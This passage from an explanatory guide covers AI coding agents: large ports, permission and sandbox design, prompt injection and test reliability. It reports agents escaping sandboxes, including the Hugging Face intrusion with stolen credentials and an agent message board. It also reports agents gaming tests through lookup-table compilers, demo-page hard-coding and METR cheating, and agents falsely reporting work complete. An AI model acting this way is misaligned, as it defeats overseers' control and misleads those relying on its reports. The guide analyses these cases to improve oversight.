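Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a guide, `PORTING.md`. Agents then worked out how long the data in Bun's structures had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in `LIFETIMES.tsv`. Other agents reviewed both files for mistakes and contradictions, and Sumner read them himself. An error in either could have spread through hundreds of files, so he tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

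Some problems did not appear in the trial. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the repository began to interfere with each other's unfinished work through Git commands. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands and later split the work across four copies, with 16 agents on each. One agent wrote each translation, two others checked it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections.

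None of the resulting code worked at first. After the agents had sorted out the dependencies between its parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became a list of jobs. Some agents then got functions to compile by replacing them with empty stubs. Sumner changed the process instead of repairing the stubs by hand, telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

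The most important check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could run unchanged against the Rust version. On Linux the suite had 60,624 tests, containing nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port when every test passed on every platform, and reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

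The reviewing agents caught errors that the compiler missed. Each reviewer saw only the changed lines, without the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the changes were wrong. In one example Sumner shows, the code compiled but would have freed memory while another library was still using it.

The model calls would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the work. The comparison with three engineers for a year is his own estimate, and he says the team would never have spent that year on a rewrite. Realistically, the team would have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time.

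By July he knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. One came from a failed handoff between stages. An agent had set a limit to a placeholder value of 64 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the proper one. No later phase did, so Bun could store only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects reached the limit. About 4% of the new code was also still in blocks marked `unsafe`, where Rust doesn't enforce all of its memory rules.

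The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. In one test, memory use after 2,000 builds fell from 6.7 gigabytes to about 0.6. Claude Code has run on the port since June, and Willison (2026) independently confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program on his computer.

### A C compiler built by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment that its author, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, ran in early 2026. He had a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions for a processor. The compiler had to be able to build Linux. The agents worked for two weeks and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust in nearly 2,000 sessions.

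Each session started with no memory of the earlier ones, so the project depended on notes. The agents kept instructions and progress files up to date, and often recorded failed approaches when they were stuck on a bug. No agent was in charge, so each one claimed a job by creating a file with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, so that the others would choose a different job.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback the agents received. He collected existing test suites for compilers and wrote scripts to build well-known open-source programs. The tests printed only a few lines and saved the rest to files, to keep the agents' context clear. They also had a fast mode that ran a 1% or 10% sample of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours on testing. He left the code to the agents and calls the work autonomous, but he kept watching for their mistakes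 and adding tests to catch them.

The 16 agents worked well in parallel while there were many separate failures to fix. Compiling Linux was a single huge job, so they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having his test program build most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the result failed to run, the new compiler had probably miscompiled one of those files, so different agents could work on different bugs.

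The model calls cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. The finished compiler built a working Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most test suites, but it still had serious faults. It relied on GCC for one early part of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own tools for the last steps of building a program were unreliable. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

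The simple formula for compounding errors doesn't account for the growth of the code. As the compiler grew, each change could break more working code, and better tests only partly compensated. The project seems to have been close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could build a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, so the limit may have moved again since.

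### Why these tasks suited agents

Both projects had a reliable standard for correct behaviour before the agents started. The old version of Bun already did what the new one had to do, and the agents could use GCC to check how a C program should behave. They therefore rarely needed to ask what people wanted. Most of the checks also came from other people, so an agent that misunderstood the task could not just write tests to match its mistake. A failure before release wasted little more than tokens.

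Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the C compiler and was generally impressed (summarised in Willison, 2026). He concluded that rewriting and translating code are becoming natural work for AI, while software design and long-term maintenance matter more. His conclusion fits both projects, but two successes from one company can't show how often such projects fail.

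Most software work lacks such a standard. The shop has no existing program to check its foreign customers' totals against, because it hasn't yet decided how vouchers, taxes and refunds will work for them. It could still make part of the job resemble the Bun port by having an agent first move the present calculations into the new design without changing any results. The agent could then run the old and new code on last year's orders and compare every total. People would need to settle the foreign rules only after the totals matched, and the agent could then add them.

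## What should an agent be allowed to do without asking?

To compare the old and new totals on last year's orders, the shop's agent has to read those orders, which contain customers' names and addresses. It doesn't need to change the orders, email anyone or touch the live website. An agent can do whatever its harness and its machine let it do, so somebody has to decide beforehand which permissions it gets. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that how much freedom an agent has is a design decision, and that it needn't increase automatically when the model becomes more capable.

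The decision depends mainly on how far the effects of each power reach and how easily someone can undo them.

| Power | What it can affect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Nothing directly, though the agent may later pass on what it read | Nothing to undo unless something leaks |
| Editing a copy of the code | The copy | Delete the copy |
| Running code | Anything the program can reach on that machine | Easy on a disposable machine, hard on a developer's laptop |
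| Using the network | Outside services, and any private data the agent can read | Nobody can recall data that has left |
| Using credentials | Whatever the account can change | Cancel the credential, then find and repair what it changed |
| Merging | The version that every developer works from | Reverse the change, ideally before others build on it |
| Deploying | Customers | Restore the old version, then refund anyone it overcharged |
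| Publishing | Anyone | Delete the original and accept that copies survive |

The order is rough because one permission can give an agent another. A program the agent runs can use any password it can read. If the shop keeps its deployment key in an ordinary file, an agent allowed to run code can also deploy, even if its instructions forbid it.

### Approving each action

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked most users before it ran a command or changed a file. In principle, this protects against any harmful action the user can recognise, including those that no rule covers. But each request interrupts the user, and a long task can produce hundreds of them.

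Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Such a high rate is weak evidence that anyone is supervising the agent, but it doesn't prove carelessness either, because most requests are harmless. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all requests, and a user who clicks without reading approves 100%. Only their responses to the five dangerous requests distinguish them.

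Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better at work. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces these requests. Still, low stakes don't easily explain the decline, since they were low from the start. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes the same problem at Cursor, where people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests.

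Many people turn off approval requests to avoid the interruptions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start with all of them bypassed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

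Supervising an agent by interrupting it seems sensible for edits and tests, which a person can stop and reverse. It works badly for deleting a database, because the deletion may finish before the person has read the command. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases), so the higher interruption rate doesn't show that they are catching dangerous actions.

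An agent could interrupt people less by asking only before irreversible actions. In the same study, only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by agents using Anthropic's models appeared irreversible, so an agent following this rule would ask about once in every 125 actions. The 0.8% is an estimate that Claude produced by classifying each call separately, so it doesn't account for calls that are harmless alone but might cause harm together.

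### Free action inside a sandbox

Developers can instead let an agent act freely inside a sandbox, an environment whose limits are enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine. The agent might be able to use a copy of the project and a short list of websites, but not see any other files. Nothing the model writes can change these limits, so they protect the rest of the machine from both mistakes and malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced sandboxing for Claude Code, reports that it reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use.

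A sandbox doesn't prevent an agent from misusing the access it allows. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with any network access can leak data it can read, and that one with write access to a project can damage the project. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so its file tools and MCP connections run outside it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic prefers fixed limits to relying on permission requests or the model's judgment, but had to revise its designs after failures along permitted network routes.

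Strict limits also rule out useful work, since an agent without network access can't read online documentation or open a pull request. Someone has to approve each new kind of access and decide how broad it should be. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### A second model as the approver

Both companies now let another model answer most of the remaining requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without a check. A classifier examines riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read, so that these can't mislead it. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a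 session, Claude Code goes back to asking a human.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a narrower role for the second model. The agent works in a sandbox, and the second model approves or denies only its requests to act outside it. OpenAI says that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval, and that the reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. That rate is as poor a measure of the quality of supervision as the human approval rate.

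Anthropic's experiment is more informative. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so having them check as well would have stopped very few more.

Dangerous commands that an agent attempts in earnest may be harder to judge. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which agents inside Anthropic had gone beyond what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

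At that miss rate, and if misses are independent, there is an 84% chance (1 − 0.83¹⁰) that at least one of ten dangerous attempts gets through. A classifier therefore needs a sandbox around it, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended at launch. The classifier seems much better than a tired person clicking "approve", but Anthropic still advises people to review changes to important live systems themselves.

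### Text that nobody has vetted

An agent that looks into the shop's discount bug may read a customer's complaint, a library's documentation and a stranger's answer on a forum. Nobody at the shop has checked any of this text, and the agent has to open a page to find out what it contains. The text then enters the model's context as tokens, just like the user's request. The harness can label where each part came from, but the labels only help if the model acts on them.

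An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in text that an agent is likely to read, a technique called prompt injection. A forum answer might tell the agent to send the shop's settings file, including its payment password, to an outside address for "diagnosis". The user's instructions have authority because the user is responsible for the project and can decide what may happen to it. The person who wrote the forum answer can't give the agent permission to send the file, however official the answer looks.

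Agents should treat text they find as information about how to do the task, never as permission to change the task or do more than the user allowed. They can't ignore every instruction they find, because an installation guide, for example, is almost entirely instructions.

Some models are now good at resisting malicious instructions in the text they read. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's automatic review. Even with auto mode off, the Claude models fell for only about one attempt in 1,100, so the test is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness. Real attackers can also keep adapting their text. An agent that reads strangers' writing is safer if it can't reach secrets or can't send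 them out.

### A pull request against instructions

Text an agent finds while working can displace the user's instructions even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. While attempting the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the model found a real improvement. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the contest instructs entrants to open a pull request on GitHub.

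OpenAI expected the sandbox to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at this point. The new model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions, then opened a public pull request. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method, and several later records cite it.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. In one of those, the model had tried without good reason to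 access other employees' machines, which others might rate as more severe. OpenAI then restored limited access.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A much more serious incident became public that same week. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent system had broken into its servers. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

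OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off safeguards that its released products use. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access except to install software packages through an internal service.

Instead, they got past the controls and onto the internet, where they looked for solutions to their test problems. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 10 and 13 July they used exposed login credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production workers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

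The agents had also turned the package service into a message board. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that reasoned the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" but carried on. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code until a different agent posted "GO" on their message board, which it took as authorisation even though the message carried none. Some agents read the board and refused to take part.

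People had missed earlier warnings. An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI has since restricted access to the model most responsible and isolated its research systems more strictly. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automated monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tool use. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made that judgment after improving the monitor with hindsight.

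This was a hacking test with safeguards off, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary coding agent would do the same. In a later test, OpenAI's production harness and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But both incidents began with a sandbox that its owners trusted, so even a sandboxed agent needs someone to watch for escape attempts.

### Mistaken actions and unauthorised ones

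Tests and review can catch mistakes an agent makes in permitted work, such as getting the shop's voucher rule wrong. They can miss work done without permission, because the finished code may be fine. The model that opened the GitHub pull request acted without permission, but its work was good and other entrants were glad to use it.

Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" and deleted branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. An agent may also delete a shared resource after mistaking it for its own test copy. Clearer names and instructions can prevent these misunderstandings. They do little to stop an agent that notes it may be out of scope and continues, so the limit on such an agent has to be outside the model.

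### Permissions for rebuilding the shop's totals

The shop could divide up the powers for its new totals as follows.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Can someone check it easily? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code, edit a copy and run tests | Yes, by deleting the copy | Yes, from the changes and test results | Free, inside the sandbox |
| Compare totals on last year's orders | Not if customer data leaks | The totals yes, a leak no | Free, on a copy without names or addresses and with no network |
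| Read documentation and tax rules online | Not if the agent sends something out | Partly, from a log | Listed sites only, in a session without the orders |
| Install a new library | Mostly, on a disposable machine | Not easily | A second model checks, and a person decides whether to keep it |
| Open a pull request in the private repository | Yes, by closing it | Yes | Free |
| Merge the change | Usually | Yes, if it is small | A person approves |
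| Deploy the new totals | The code yes, wrong charges only by refund | Yes, by trying a few orders first | A person approves |
| Change past orders | Only from a backup | Not easily | Never |
| Email customers about new prices | No | Yes, by reading it | The agent drafts, a person sends |

With this arrangement the agent stops a few times instead of hundreds, and each time somebody has a finished change or message to read. People seem to read what they are asked to approve when the question is worth their time. Claude Code users who accept 97% of permission requests reject 39% of the plans it shows them. The shop should keep the deployment key, the live database's password and access to its email account out of the sandbox, because the agent may disregard an instruction not to use them.

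## Do passing tests show that the work is right?

The online shop's agent can run tests repeatedly, and by the time anyone reviews its work, it will usually report that they all pass. A passing test shows that the code gave the expected result in one case. How much the tests show about the work as a whole depends on which cases they cover and whether the expected results are correct.

### How an agent uses test results

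To fix the lost discount, the agent would typically work in this order:

1. It reproduces the fault by changing the address on a discounted order, and gets a total of £105 instead of £95.
2. It writes a test that expects £95 and runs it to make sure that it fails.
3. It edits the call in `shipping.py` to include the discount code.
4. It runs the new test, which should now pass, and the old ones, which should still pass.
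5. If a test fails, it reads the error message, changes the code and goes back to step 4.

The second step is needed because a test that already passes before the fix can't show that the fix worked. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that SWE-bench grades patches with the same two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests check that the patch fixes the problem, and pass-to-pass tests check that it hasn't broken anything else.

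Agents can misread test results. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes how an outdated instruction led agents to run a test command that appeared to succeed but ran no tests. A test may also fail because it is out of date. In a Django task from *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), only one test failed after the agent's patch, and the right solution was to update that test. The agent recognised this option but kept rerunning the same tests without changing anything.

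An outdated test is harder to notice when it still passes. In one case from *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), Codex ran the full suite, repaired the tests that failed and stopped once everything passed. An agent that works this way never looks for passing tests that no longer check the right thing.

Agents are also quick to dismiss failed tests. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on developing software features in 2 to 10 stages. In 367 stages the agent's last test run failed, and in 321 of those the agent declared that the failure was unrelated to its changes or had existed before them. The agent had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of the 321.

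### What different checks can establish

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it could miss at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Types | Every part of the code receives the kind of value it requires | A 10% discount applied as 1%, since both are numbers |
| Unit tests | One function gives the expected results for the inputs tried | A call elsewhere that leaves out the discount code |
| Integration tests | Several parts work together in the cases tried | A sequence of edits that nobody tried |
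| Comparison with an earlier version | The new code gives the same results as the old on the inputs compared | A fault that both versions share, or a rule that the old version never had |
| Formal proof | The code meets its written specification for every input the specification covers | A wrong rule in the specification |

A type checker examines code without running it, so its guarantee isn't limited to the cases someone tried. It would have rejected the faulty call in `shipping.py` if `apply_discount` had required a discount code. The shop made the discount code optional because many orders have none. The function could instead require every caller to pass either a discount code or an explicit "no discount", and the checker would then catch any call that passed neither.

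When a new program is compared with an earlier version, the old program's output provides the expected answers. For the shop, these would be the old program's totals on last year's orders. Bun's existing test suite gave its port a similar advantage.

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a computer can check step by step. For instance, the shop could prove that no order costs less than its delivery charge. Testing can't establish that, because there are too many possible orders to try. But somebody first has to state the rule exactly. If they write that vouchers come off before tax and the shop wants them taken off afterwards, the proof only confirms that the code follows the wrong rule.

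### A wrong change that passes

Suppose customers can edit three details during checkout: the delivery address, the payment card and the delivery date. A valid discount should survive all three edits, but the tests for discounted orders cover only the first two. An agent writes this:

```
def total_after_edit(order, edited):
    if edited in ("address", "card"):
        return total(order, order.discount_code)
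    return total(order, None)
```

| What the customer edits | Correct total | Total from this code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | £95 | £95 | Passes |
| Payment card | £95 | £95 | Passes |
| Delivery date | £95 | £105 | None |

The shop also has a test in which a customer without a discount changes the date and pays £105. This test passes too, and it runs the function's last line. A coverage tool, which measures how much of the code the tests run, would therefore show 100% for this function, even though no test combines a discount with a new date.

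The C compiler that Carlini's agents built has a gap of this kind. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) ran it on 299 tests, and it passed 83.3%. About half of the tests came from the GCC torture suite, a collection of over 900 programs that the compiler's developers had already used as their target. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the torture suite, which checks that valid programs give the right output but doesn't check that a compiler rejects invalid ones.

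### When the agent writes its own tests

If an agent misreads the requirement as covering only addresses and cards, it will write both the code and the tests on that assumption. The tests can still catch a slip, such as adding the discount instead of subtracting it, but they can't catch the misreading because their expected results are based on it.

In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 built an engine for laying out web pages. It passed every test it could see but gave floats (boxes that text flows around) the wrong size. Only 2 of the visible tests involved floats, compared with 22 of the hidden ones. In 52% of all failed steps in the study, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement.

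The value of a pass depends on how often the tests would also accept wrong work. Let p be the share of changes that are right, a the chance that the tests accept a right change, and b the chance that they accept a wrong one. Then:

share of passing changes that are right = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose 60% of changes are right, and the tests accept 95% of right changes and 20% of wrong ones. About 88% of the changes that pass are then right. But if the agent writes the tests and keeps editing until they pass, both acceptance rates approach 100%. The share of passing changes that are right then falls back toward 60%, so a pass is almost no evidence that a change is right.

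*FeatureArc* comes close to this extreme. The agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Where the agents' tests covered every requirement, the pass rate on the hidden tests was only slightly higher, at 54.9%.

The agents' tests may still have helped them fix mistakes, so these figures don't show that the tests were useless. The hidden tests can also fail an agent over a wrong name or type. But Wang and colleagues examined 60 cases in which an agent had tested every requirement and still failed. For the first result the agent got wrong, the correct answer was stated outright in the specifications in 34 cases, followed from them in another 12, and followed from the existing code in the other 14.

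Undetected errors then spread to later stages. After a failed stage, agents missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time, and when their own tests passed, the hidden tests also passed in only 24.5% of cases. The agents completed 62.7% of first stages but only 28.5% of whole features. A person can prevent much of this spread by checking the first stage before the agent starts the second.

Writing a correct test for a bug is hard even when the agent isn't testing its own code. In *REAgent* (2026), only 12.97% of the tests that models wrote directly from an issue were correct, meaning they reproduced the bug and passed once the developers' fix was applied. A more elaborate method raised this to between 23% and 46%. Imperfect tests still helped the agents repair more bugs, but *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that a wrong test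 can misdirect a repair.

Tests written by the project's developers are a better guide than the agent's own, though not a reliable one. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at 893 runs of a small model, Qwen3.6-27B, in which the agent had seen at least one test pass. The agent's patches passed the hidden tests 72% of the time when it had run the part of the project's test suite where those tests belonged, and 60% of the time when it had run only a script of its own.

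### Faulty tests in the benchmarks

A test can reject correct work or accept bad work. If a shop's tests reject correct code, the agent wastes time changing it. Accepting bad code is more dangerous, because customers pay the wrong price while the tests pass. Benchmarks make both errors, and the best-known audits have mostly found correct work being rejected.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human experts screened for fairness. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks from the set that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of these tasks.

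In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. An agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. For example, one task's tests covered three faults, but its description included only one, in a mathematical function.

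The 59.4% applies only to a group of 138 tasks chosen because a model struggled with them. The 82 flawed tasks in that group make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the 362 tasks outside it may include more flawed ones. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then investigated these under human supervision and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers working separately judged 249 broken (34.1%). *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a developer's independent audit of the whole set, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

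The best score on this benchmark had reached 80.3%. Even if that model solved every sound task, it must also have passed broken tasks equal to 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Some of these passes may be lucky guesses about what the tests required, and others may come from memory, since OpenAI found that models could recite some of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

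Some tests were too lenient and let incomplete work through. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the agents' investigation put the figure at 4.1%. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* cites research in which stronger tests rejected about one in five of the top agents' patches that the original tests had accepted. An audit that starts from tasks models fail will find few errors of this kind, because lenient tests make models more likely to pass.

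### What maintainers made of patches that passed

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared SWE-bench's test results with maintainers' judgment. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests.

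The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' results by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

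The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. In the first two cases, the patch passed the tests but didn't work properly. In the third, the patch may have worked, so the rejections don't show that half of the passing patches were faulty. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models.

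The agents had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors usually get. The maintainers worked on old issues from three projects, without their normal automatic checks. The newest model dates from 2025, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. However, METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

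The maintainers also looked at those 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid patch wrongly rejected on only one issue. This rate is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI picked out the tasks most likely to have unfair tests, and it counted tests that could reject a correct solution, whether or not the patch being tested was correct. With only 27 issues, the true rate in METR's sample could also be several times higher than one in 27.

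### Satisfying the tests and missing the purpose

Developers often train coding models by rewarding attempts at tasks that pass the tests, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did. A trick that works only for the tested inputs earns the same reward as a general solution, so training can strengthen both. Researchers call such tricks reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several forms, including changing the tests, interfering with the program that runs them, and writing code that works only for the examples in the tests.

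Zhao and colleagues give an extreme example. They asked agents to build 30 programs, such as databases and compilers, with visible tests that mostly tried one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined the same features. One C compiler that Codex produced was only a table of about 2,900 lines, which stored the outputs Codex got by running the visible test programs through GCC. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. In the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that selected the best attempt chose the table because it used only the visible score.

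Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, agents wrote each feature separately and the features failed in combination. For example, one database could join tables and group rows, but could not group the rows of joined tables. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between the visible and hidden scores as reward hacking. That seems too broad, since an honest agent can fail the harder tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also distinguishes cheating from failure. But either way, the visible tests are just as misleading to the person who delegated the work. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

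Agents can also build the wrong thing without gaming the tests. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a web page table as a library other developers could reuse. The table had sorting, selection and resizable columns, and the agent had a working original to copy. 222 tests ran against a demonstration page, because the table needed a page to appear on.

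In six runs without access to the tests, the agent delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In twelve other runs, it could run the tests while working. It did so in eleven, and passed 221 or 222 tests in each. But in seven of those eleven, it had written some or all of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, leaving that part of the library unused or missing. When Ma and colleagues disabled the library's column resizing in one such run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. Another run produced only a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent reported that it had built the library.

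The choice of model made a large difference. This happened in all five GPT-5.5 runs that used the tests, including two in which the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". It happened in two of six runs with Claude Opus 4.7, and never under those instructions.

### How often agents game tests

METR (2026) found a more direct form of cheating when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its June report defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

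| How METR treats attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success rewards the model for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

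None of this shows how often agents game tests in ordinary work, and the rates in experiments depend heavily on the set-up. The ImpossibleBench benchmark changes tests so that they contradict the task, so an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that ImpossibleBench found cheating rates of around 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 in one setting. It also points out that many of the supposed cheats in ImpossibleBench were corrections to a wrong test, which a developer might welcome. In its own experiments, *EvilGenie* found some cheating on problems that the agents could have solved honestly.

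Records of real work are more relevant evidence, but gaming is hard to see in them, because a developer who trusts a passing test has no reason to complain. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions. Of the problems it classified, 10.2% were agents doing more than the developer had asked, and 2.9% were mistakes in running commands, such as testing the wrong target. Neither category measures gaming. Ma and colleagues also leave open how common their result is outside the one task they studied. It therefore seems safer to design the checks so that an agent gains nothing by gaming them than to rely on gaming being rare.

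### Checks the agent can't aim at

An agent can't tailor its code to tests it knows nothing about, but hiding only the tests' source isn't enough. In *Building to the Test*, the agents saw only the tests' names and whether each one passed, and they still targeted the score. A team should therefore run its hidden tests once, after the agent has finished, and replace any it later has to reveal.

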